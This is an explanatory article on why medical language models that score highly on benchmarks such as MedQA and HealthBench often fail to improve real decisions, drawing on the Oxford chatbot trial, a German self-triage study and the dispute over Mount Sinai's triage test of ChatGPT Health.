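# Why accurate medical AI may not improve the decisions of patients and clinicians

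## How a model's answer reaches a decision

Medical language models are programs that write answers to health questions. Most are general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A few are products for clinicians that search the medical literature before replying. Both kinds do well on medical examinations, but the people who consult them gain less than those results suggest. In a trial by Oxford researchers with 1,298 members of the public, people with a chatbot made no better decisions than people without one. A correct answer helps a patient only if someone gives the model the right facts, reads the answer, believes it and acts on it.

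### What medical benchmarks test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. The best known in medicine is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*. They took its questions from professional licensing exams, with 12,723 multiple-choice questions in English and more in Chinese. Many open with a vignette, a written case that stands in for a real patient. In a sample question on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard, a 27-year-old woman has a genetic disease of a chloride transporter and a history of chronic bronchitis, and the candidate must choose the likely result of a vitamin deficiency from four options. Answering correctly requires recognising cystic fibrosis, recalling that it hinders the absorption of fat and therefore of vitamin K, and knowing that a lack of vitamin K slows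 blood clotting.

In 2020, Jin and colleagues' best method answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. By April 2026, the top three models on the leaderboard all scored above 96%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have little room to improve. It also warns that developers may have trained their models on the questions, which have been public since 2020.

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test models in conditions closer to ordinary use. Its conversations imitate both lay users and clinicians, Fierce Healthcare reported in *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Language models generated most of the 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 grading criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a newer Chinese benchmark. Each criterion carries positive or negative points,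 as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, and another language model checks which criteria an answer meets. For example, a rubric might give 6 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 4 for asking about current medicines, and deduct 5 for naming a dose. An answer that does only the first earns 6 of the 10 possible points. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that 40% of the answers were wrong.

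A model's HealthBench score also depends on which criteria are counted. In a chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 32.0% and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 67.2%. On the version that uses only criteria validated by at least two physicians, the same models scored 88.7% and 95.7%.

HealthBench Professional, a harder test related to HealthBench, has 525 queries of the kind clinicians put to a model in their work. Its scores are adjusted for length because an answer's length can sway an automatic grader. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported a score of 63.4% for that model, compared with 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI built the test and ran the Claude models through it, so a separate check is useful. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) tested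 22 models on five benchmarks, including HealthBench Professional. Gemini 4 Argon came first overall with 49.1 points out of 100, while GPT-6 Astra led on the two benchmarks of clinical reasoning. On HealthBench Professional, all ten leading models scored higher on communication with patients (median 69.1) than on clinical decision-making (median 55.5).

None of these tests includes a user who receives the model's answer. An exam question contains every fact the model needs. HealthBench fixes the user's messages in advance and grades only the model's reply. Such scores measure something close to standalone accuracy: how often the model is right when it gets the whole case and answers without a user. Of the 388 candidate benchmarks that InclusionMed collected, only 79 involved several rounds of interaction. Its final selection contains none that primarily evaluates help for patients and the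 public. InclusionMed considered HealthBench but excluded it because the scores of strong and weak models were too similar.

### How many people use them

Use has grown much faster than that kind of testing. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions, including questions about insurance and healthy habits as well as symptoms. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. An earlier KFF poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had done so at least once in the past year.

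In the May poll, 44% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true. Monthly users were more confident (69% thought they could), though KFF did not test whether they were right. Some users have no doctor to catch a mistake. About one in five said the cost of seeing a provider, or not having a regular one, was a major reason for turning to AI.

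Doctors use AI too, mostly for paperwork and reading. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in early 2026. It found that 72% had at least one AI tool in their work, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. Patients seldom mention their own use to their doctors. Of the physicians surveyed, 29% said that no patient had ever told them about using AI, while 30% believed that most of their patients were probably using it.

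### The steps from answer to outcome

Five steps separate what a model can produce from what a patient gains. First, the user, who may be the patient or a doctor typing on the patient's behalf, chooses what to tell the model. Second, the model answers. Third, the user notices the answer and understands it. Fourth, the user weighs it against their own view and acts. Fifth, the patient's health changes or stays the same.

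Maria, an invented patient aged 52, flew home from a long trip on Sunday. On Tuesday her left calf is swollen, warm and sore. If she gives a good model all these facts in one message, its answer names deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein that can travel to the lungs, and includes advice to see a doctor the same day. That answer is correct, but she could fail to benefit from it at any step between her symptoms and her decision.

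A patient with calf pain after a flight may type only that her calf hurts when she climbs the stairs, because the flight seems irrelevant to her and she has not compared one leg with the other. A reply about muscle strain is then reasonable, and the model can correct it only by asking her for more information. Current models are weak at asking. When *InclusionMed* sorted the criteria of HealthBench Professional into eight kinds, those on gathering and clarifying information had the lowest median pass rate, 66.1%, and ranked last for seven of the ten leading models.

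If Maria does mention everything, the model may still put muscle strain first and suggest a few days' rest, even if it would have picked the clot from four options in an exam. If the reply is correct, she may stop reading at the second of six listed causes when the clot is fourth, or she may think "same-day assessment" means that she should ring today for an appointment next week.

Maria may also understand the advice and disagree with it. Her sister had the same ache last year and it was nothing, so Maria waits. This is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring the model's advice when it is right. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong. Urging people to trust a model more can reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

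Finally, Maria may follow the model's advice and end up no healthier. The scan may show only a strained muscle, the clinic may have no scanner, or she may already have had an appointment the next morning at which her doctor would have found the clot in time. Her decision was still sound given what she knew. Studies of clinics therefore need both process measures, which record what the clinician did, such as whether the doctor ordered the right scan, and outcome measures, which record what happened to the patient.

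Small losses at each step multiply. Suppose a model is right in 96% of cases when it has the facts. If users supply the facts 90% of the time, understand the correct reply 90% of the time and then act on it 90% of the time, all four steps succeed in about 70% of cases (0.96 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The share of good decisions could be higher, because some people would have made the right decision without advice and others notice a wrong answer and overrule it.

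### Three comparisons

Researchers who study these tools compare up to three performances on a task: the person alone, the model alone, and the person with the model's help, which is called assisted performance.

If doctors alone diagnose 60 of 100 cases correctly, the model alone 90, and doctors with the model 70, the tool has helped the doctors with a net ten cases, but they still get 20 fewer right than the model alone. The comparison with doctors alone helps decide whether to give them the tool, while the comparison with the model alone shows whether the doctor's judgement improves on the model's answer, which matters to anyone who wants a human to review everything a model produces. Doing better than one doesn't imply doing better than the other. If the doctors alone scored 85, the model 60 and the two together 75, the pair would beat the model, but the doctors would do better without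 it. When person and model together beat both, the result is called complementarity, a much stronger finding than beating only one.

People tested without the model are seldom unaided, since they can often still use a search engine or a textbook. The model tested alone usually gets a finished vignette in which somebody has already picked out the relevant facts, whereas Maria has to pick them out herself. That harder task explains part of the gap between assisted performance and the model's standalone accuracy, so the gap is not entirely due to people ignoring good advice.

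Many impressive results compare a model alone with a person alone, without testing a person who uses the model. In its 2026 work on ChatGPT, OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to health conversations, with unlimited time and the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models, 3,500 in all, and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians' own. This is good evidence about the quality of the replies, but it doesn't show what a patient would have done after reading either one. In decision theory, the value of information depends on how much it improves the choice of the person who acts on it.

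### How to read the trials

Researchers run experiments to find out what people do with a model's answers. In a randomized trial, they randomly assign participants to work with or without the tool, so any other difference between the groups is due to chance. The control group works without the tool, or with whatever it would ordinarily use. In a crossover design, each participant works under both conditions in turn, and researchers compare that person's results between the two. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.

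*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 500 questions from MedQA. GPT-5 answered 96.2% correctly (interval 94.1% to 97.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro 94.6% (92.3% to 96.3%). The intervals overlap a good deal, and a direct test found no significant difference between the models. The same caution applies to trials with people. If the interval around the difference between two groups includes zero, the trial has not shown that the tool helped. If that interval is also wide, the trial has not shown that the tool was useless either.

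Trials also lag behind the models. Recruiting people, running a study and publishing it takes months or years. The main trials and experiments with language models have used systems from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4, and stronger ones are now in use. GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, already has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page. A better model should make fewer mistakes of its own, and it may recover more of what users leave out. The physicians on OpenAI's panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed less often than older models or other physicians to ask for needed context. That could fix the first two steps of the chain. It is much harder to infer from a benchmark whether people will also read, believe and act on the better answers. After running a benchmark, Vishwanath and colleagues called for clinical trials with patient-centred outcomes.

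## Members of the public using chatbots: the Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the Oxford trial, in which chatbots did not improve people's choices of where to seek care. People with a chatbot also named relevant medical conditions less often than people who used their usual sources.

### Ten cases and two questions

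The Oxford team recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies. It randomly assigned them to four groups, each balanced to resemble the national population. One group of 340 people used OpenAI's GPT-4o, 343 used Meta's Llama 3, which anyone can download and adapt, and 314 used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The 301 people in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS).

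Participants with a chatbot had to message it at least once per case and did not know which model they had. Each person handled up to two cases, and the team kept recruiting until every group had given 600 responses.

Three doctors wrote the ten cases. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema, caused by a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). The others range from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). Every case also includes irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out the facts that mattered.

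The doctors revised each case until all three agreed on the best disposition, meaning where to seek care. The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the team merged their lists into an answer key.

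For each case, participants said which healthcare service they needed and which specific medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. The choice of service had to match the doctors' choice exactly. The list of conditions was scored as correct if at least one entry matched the answer key, with some allowance for spelling. Longer lists were therefore more likely to be scored as correct, but participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

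### Where the correct conditions were lost

The team also gave the cases and questions directly to the models, 600 times each. The table compares the models' results with those of people who used them.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
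| Relevant conditions per participant's response (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chose the correct disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of responses, but participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than all three chatbot groups, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean the control group succeeded 76% more often. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* put the shares at more than 40% for the control group and about 35% for chatbot users. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

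Across the three models, chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in an average of about 69% of conversations, roughly 26 percentage points below their standalone accuracy. The share of participants who listed a relevant condition in their final answer was about 34 points lower still. So even when a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, the user listed one only about half the time, and some of those users may have thought of it themselves. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions.

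Participants struggled to pick the correct condition from the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct. Random choice from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' judgement added less than five percentage points.

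The middle figures in this sequence are less reliable than the others. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the conditions from each conversation and instructed it to return any condition mentioned in the reply, so a passing mention counted the same as a firm recommendation. If the chatbots often named the right condition only in passing, their replies explain part of the second loss, and the way users read them explains less of it.

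### What people typed and what came back

To find out how conversations went wrong, the researchers read 30 of them, one picked at random for each combination of model and case. In 16 of the 30, the user's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either in response to the model's questions or unprompted.

In a conversation about gallstones, the participant did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes such a conversation, in which the model suggested indigestion. It also reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to be the user's fault. The count in the published paper supports a weaker claim, that about half of the first messages in a small sample were incomplete.

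It is also harsh to call this "user error". As Bean and colleagues point out, doctors interview their patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. These chatbots mostly left users to work out which symptoms to mention. People don't seem to mind being asked. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a Google study, lay people valued a chatbot that asked for context first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

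The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, it wrote almost entirely about a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. Although all the participants were in the UK, one reply recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line.

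In the best-known example, two people described the student's headache to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The Oxford researchers present this as very similar messages getting opposite advice, but only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic sign of a bleed around the brain, so a good doctor would also have found that message more alarming. The first reply was still a mistake, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, which is on the doctors' answer key for this case. The model could also have asked how the headache started.

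Participants used the chatbots in quite different ways. Several asked mainly closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes. Two seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person; one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld some facts, then used them to test the model's suggestions. In a case of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

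Thirty conversations are enough to show what kinds of failure occur, but too few to estimate how common each kind is. The team has published the full set of conversations, and others have begun to study it. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters scored the longest conversations from two of the cases, using an instrument designed to assess how doctors talk to patients. They had trouble applying it to text. For example, when a model failed to reply, one rater interpreted this as a technical fault and the other as hostile behaviour.

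### Choosing where to seek care

For most patients, knowing what level of care to seek matters more than knowing the diagnosis. Maria, the invented traveller with the swollen calf, needs to see a doctor the same day, and she can do that without having heard of deep vein thrombosis.

The models were much weaker at choosing the correct disposition, and alone they did so 56.3% of the time on average. Participants in the three chatbot groups chose correctly at most 44.2% of the time, and none of these groups differed significantly from the control group. Overall, 43.0% of responses were correct, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

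The gap between model and user was therefore about 12 points for dispositions, compared with about 60 for conditions. With Llama 3, the gap for dispositions was small enough that it could be due to chance. If every Llama 3 user had copied the answer the model gave when it saw the whole case, just over half would still have chosen the wrong service. The contrast that made the trial famous, 94.9% against 34.5%, is for naming conditions. It is a poor guide to how many good decisions users missed, because the models were right less often about dispositions.

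People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. Developers have a reason to make chatbots cautious, which could send many healthy people to hospital, so the researchers looked for signs of excess caution. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not significant.

Some of the team's public statements go further than these results. Rebecca Payne, the general practitioner who led the medical side of the study, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". Bean and colleagues write in a summary that readers are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports that advice for naming a condition, but it found no difference in deciding where to go.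 With 600 responses per group, it could have missed a difference of around five percentage points. The advice to lie down in a dark room with a brain haemorrhage was certainly dangerous, but most people without a chatbot also chose the wrong service.

People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. Developers who rely on satisfaction scores would have counted this result as a success.

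### Exam questions and simulated patients as substitutes

Developers would like a cheaper test that produces the same results as a trial with people. Bean and colleagues tried two possible substitutes, both of which they added after registering the plan for the main trial.

One analysis used MedQA, a collection of licensing-exam questions. The researchers selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions on the trial's answer keys. For each of the three models and ten cases, they compared the model's score on the questions for that case with the accuracy of the participants who had used the model on it. The exam score was higher than participants' accuracy on conditions in all 30 comparisons and higher than their accuracy on dispositions in 26.

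The models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' scores, so the exam did not show which cases would go badly. If it had, the higher exam scores would do no harm, and they are unsurprising because the exam was easier. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Some of that mismatch may be noise, since only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage. With six questions, one extra right answer raises the score by 17 percentage points.

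The other substitute replaced the participants with a language model. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a case and the two questions, and had it consult each of the three chatbots. They ran each combination of chatbot and case ten times, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than people, getting 57.3% of dispositions and 60.7% of conditions right. Their answers also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients got the disposition right or all ten got it wrong.

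To test whether the simulation could at least rank the cases, the team ran a linear regression for each model. The coefficient is how many points higher human accuracy tends to be in a case where simulated accuracy is one point higher. A coefficient of 1 would mean that human accuracy rises point for point with simulated accuracy, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Regression coefficient (with 95% interval) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
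|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Relevant conditions | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For dispositions, if GPT-4o's simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one case than on another, its real users scored about 10 points higher. For conditions, there was no relationship. Each regression rests on only ten cases, so the intervals are wide and a moderate link remains possible, but all six intervals exclude values near 1. The test also covers just one way of simulating a patient. The instructions asked the model to use plain language and short messages, but not to leave out details such as where the pain was, as real participants did.

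### Objections to the trial

The researchers gave participants written cases instead of recruiting people who were ill, to avoid putting anyone at risk. They accept that this leaves out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. They recommend moving to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in the simpler ones.

The role-play could bias the result in either direction. A person with gallstones knows where it hurts and wants to know why, so they might describe the pain better and read the reply more carefully than someone earning a small fee. But the participants had a clear description by a doctor that included every important symptom, while a real patient has to notice the symptoms first.

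Studies of people with real concerns suggest that users leave out information even when they are not acting. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed a large set of real health conversations with chatbots and found that users may unintentionally leave out context, which can lead to misleading replies. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 people describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. The versions that asked follow-up questions produced more accurate diagnoses than the one that let the user lead. The study scored the chatbot's diagnoses rather than the users' decisions, so it is relevant only to the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial.

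A second complaint is that the participants, who were paid £2.25 each, may have hurried. Hurried people probably do worse at everything, but the control group was paid the same and still named more conditions. Carelessness could explain the difference between the groups only if it harmed chatbot users more, which is possible because a conversation takes more effort than a quick search. Dropout does not explain the difference, since between 20 and 30 people left each group after the survey stage. The researchers did, however, have to replace 98 participants whose chatbot never answered because of a technical fault.

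The third objection is that the control group could search the web. This is the right comparison for a patient or a health service, because people already have search engines and want to know whether a chatbot is better. But it means the trial cannot show whether a chatbot is better than no information. Many in the control group used the NHS website, which offers free and reliable advice for the public, so the chatbots might have compared better in a country without such a site.

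The comparison is also dated, because search engines made only limited use of AI-written summaries when the trial took place. A control group searching the web today would read many more of them, so a new trial would partly compare one language model with another.

The cases cover common conditions whose symptoms many people would recognise, and Bean and colleagues say that results might differ for rare diseases or unusual symptoms. A search engine may work less well for those, because the user has to know roughly what to look for.

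### Other trials and newer models

The most obvious objection to the trial is that its models date from 2024. The researchers reply that their results are a lower bound on what such tools can do, and that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks. They are unsure whether those gains will help users or just widen the gap between how well the model performs alone and how well people perform with it.

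The trial's data suggest where a better model could help. Knowledge of the conditions was hardly the problem, since the models already named a relevant one in 94.9% of responses. A newer model could prompt users for missing symptoms, suggest fewer wrong conditions, and make clear which suggestion matters most. It could also give better advice on where to seek care, which the old models got wrong almost half the time.

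An earlier trial shows that the quality of that advice matters. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested 600 lay people in Germany in March 2024. Each participant read a description written by a real patient and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app built to assess symptoms, and chose again. With Ada, the share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, it barely changed, going from 54.8% to 54.2%.

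The researchers entered the full description themselves and showed these participants only the resulting advice, so no participant could forget to mention a symptom. ChatGPT's advice still did not improve their decisions, so incomplete messages cannot fully explain results like Oxford's. Ada's advice did improve decisions, which is evidence against the idea that lay people are unable to use good advice from a machine.

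The harm from ChatGPT came in the mild cases, where self-care was the right choice. Correct answers in these cases fell from 16.3% to 8.1% after people read its advice, but rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada. In emergencies, correct answers went up with both tools, but there were too few such cases to be sure of the improvement. In separate interviews, some people said that a list of very different possible causes confused them and that they would see a doctor quickly to be safe. One complained that ChatGPT had put the worst possibilities first.

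The German participants thus erred towards too much care, while those in the Oxford trial erred towards too little. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two trials used different cases and scales. But they make it unlikely that a single fix, such as making every chatbot more cautious, would improve decisions everywhere.

Later models have the same weakness, at least when tested alone. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, on 45 descriptions by real patients. With an ordinary prompt, the models gave the right advice 63.3% of the time. Thirty of the 45 patients needed a non-urgent appointment, so a program that always replied "see a doctor" would have scored 66.7%. In the cases that called for self-care, the models were right only 13.4% of the time. Prompts that told them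 to reason as experienced people do under uncertainty raised this to 29.8% at best. The models' scores are averages over all ten, and the newest may have done better than the oldest.

Even if people always followed such advice, their decisions would improve only modestly. A 2025 systematic review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found that language models on their own chose the right level of care in 58% to 76% of cases, depending on the study, compared with 47% to 62% for lay people.

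Neither the Oxford trial nor the German one used a model newer than GPT-4o, so their results may not hold for the chatbots people use now. The evidence on later models comes from tests without users, or from studies like *SymptomAI* that score the chatbot's diagnosis. A more recent randomized trial, registered as NCT07250516 and listed by Syfrah, assigns lay people to DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, or to a search engine. Participants first guess without help, and the researchers compare their later answers with those of doctors and of the model alone.

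## The triage test of ChatGPT Health and the dispute over its format

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for health questions. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps to it so that replies draw on their own data. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but adds that doctors helped shape how urgently it tells people to see a clinician. Two days after the launch, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group and medical school in New York, began to test that advice. They wrote every message themselves, without patients or volunteers, so the test covers only the model's replies.

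### Sixty vignettes and four letters

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. This produced 960 answers.

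Every message included the same instructions. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message, explain its view in at most 150 words, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

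Three doctors independently used published guidelines to choose the right letter for each vignette, and they agreed closely. Half of the vignettes had one right answer. For the other half, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring letters. One vignette in this second half, about a calf that swells after a long journey, matches Maria's case, and both C and D count as correct. The scale has no letter for the same-day visit she needs.

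### Emergencies, mild cases and reassuring relatives

Among the vignettes with one right answer, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93.0% of answers when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 76.9% when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours, but only 48.4% for emergencies. In the other 33 of the 64 emergency answers, the advice was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

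Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release, describes this as more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. But all 64 answers came from two scenarios. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, in 5 of 32. During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including a stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Including these answers would have lowered the failure rate to 17%. One reviewer pointed out that the variants seldom changed the advice, so 960 answers provide much less evidence than 960 different cases would.

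At the other end of the scale, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 64.8% of answers about problems that patients could monitor at home. The figure was 95.3% when the message contained only symptoms and 34.4% when it included measurements, which most people at home don't have. Some of these mistakes are debatable. For example, the doctors chose monitoring at home for a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, although such bleeding can also raise concern about bowel cancer.

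Reassurance from friends or relatives affected only the vignettes with two acceptable answers, where it raised the share of answers that differed from the model's usual advice from 3.3% to 13.3%. Just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 answers fell below the lowest acceptable level, so the reassurance seldom made the advice unsafe. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a serious disadvantage for Black patients.

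The team also checked whether a banner with a crisis line appeared when the patient described suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results.

### What the reply changed

The instructions drew the most criticism. According to Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. One of the journal's reviewers had already suggested letting the model answer freely and sorting its answers into the four levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had tried no other wording and had chosen fixed letter answers because these leave less room for interpretation. They added the restriction to the paper's limitations. They also argued that ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with real users' incomplete messages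 than with their tidy vignettes.

In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera of Macquarie University in Sydney tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They first gave five models 17 of their own cases. In an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in prose. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. The researchers concluded that the forced choice was the main cause of the failures.

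Their own larger test did not support such a general claim. They have since revised the paper and changed "not model capability" in the title to "not only model capability". For the revision, they gave the Mount Sinai vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote each vignette as a message a patient might type, keeping the facts the same, and had a doctor check the rewrites. The models answered either with a letter or in prose, and two language models assigned a letter to each prose answer.

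The table covers the four vignettes behind the 51.6% figure. The first four rows show how often the models sent the patient to the emergency department, and they give both counts where the judges disagreed.

| | Original prompt, letter | Original wording, prose | Patient's wording, prose | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12/12 | 6/6 | 12/12 | 12/12 |
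| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12/12 | 1/6 or 5/6 | 3/12 or 6/12 | 12/12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12/12 | 5/6 or 6/6 | 7/12 or 8/12 | 12/12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4/12 | 1/6 | 0/12 | 2/12 |
| Emergencies rated too low | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |
| Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | 81.8% | 80.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% |

This time, prose made the emergency results worse. With the patient's wording, the models rated emergencies too low 50.0% of the time when they answered in prose and 20.8% of the time when they chose a letter. Accuracy across all 60 vignettes changed much less.

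The 16.7% for the original prompt is not comparable with Mount Sinai's 51.6%. The Sydney team used only one variant of each vignette, and ChatGPT Health had made one mistake on those four variants. ChatGPT Health was also unavailable in the team's region, so they tested other models through an API, which lets programs send questions to a model directly.

### One patient, two verdicts

The same models can pass or fail the ketoacidosis vignette that omits measurements. A 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes has been very thirsty today and urinating a lot. He feels a bit sick and has mild stomach discomfort, but he isn't confused, has no fever and can keep down small sips of water. The right answer is D.

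When the models had to answer his message with a single letter, they chose D in all 12 runs. In prose, they typically told him that this looked like ketoacidosis, that he should check his glucose and ketones now and get seen today, and that he should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. The scale has nothing between C, "within 24–48 hours", and D, so they usually scored "get seen today" as a C. One judge passed 3 of the 12 prose answers and the other passed 6.

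In the version of the vignette with measurements, the man's glucose is 320 mg/dL, when the normal range is 70 to 100, and his ketones are high too. If he followed the prose advice, he would see the high readings and go to the emergency department, which is the right result from an answer that probably failed the test. But he might stop reading at "get seen today" and decide that an appointment tomorrow morning is close enough. In that case, a plain D would have served him better. A judge who scores the answer as C in effect assumes that patients stop early, while one who scores it as D assumes that they follow every step. Only a study with patients could show which is more common.

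By the team's rough count, 60% of all prose answers gave such a conditional plan, in which more urgent care depended on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a direct question.

The models mostly failed the asthma vignette without measurements in every format, so the format explains less of that result. The dispute over this vignette is about which answer is correct. The full version includes a raised carbon dioxide level and a low reading on a breathing test, which the Mount Sinai doctors took as signs that the patient's breathing could soon fail. The short version leaves these out but keeps D, the emergency department, as the only correct answer. The doctor who checked answers for the Sydney team did not agree that the patient had to go there. That is one doctor's opinion against three, but asthma accounts for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 mistakes on emergencies, so the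 error count depends heavily on who is right.

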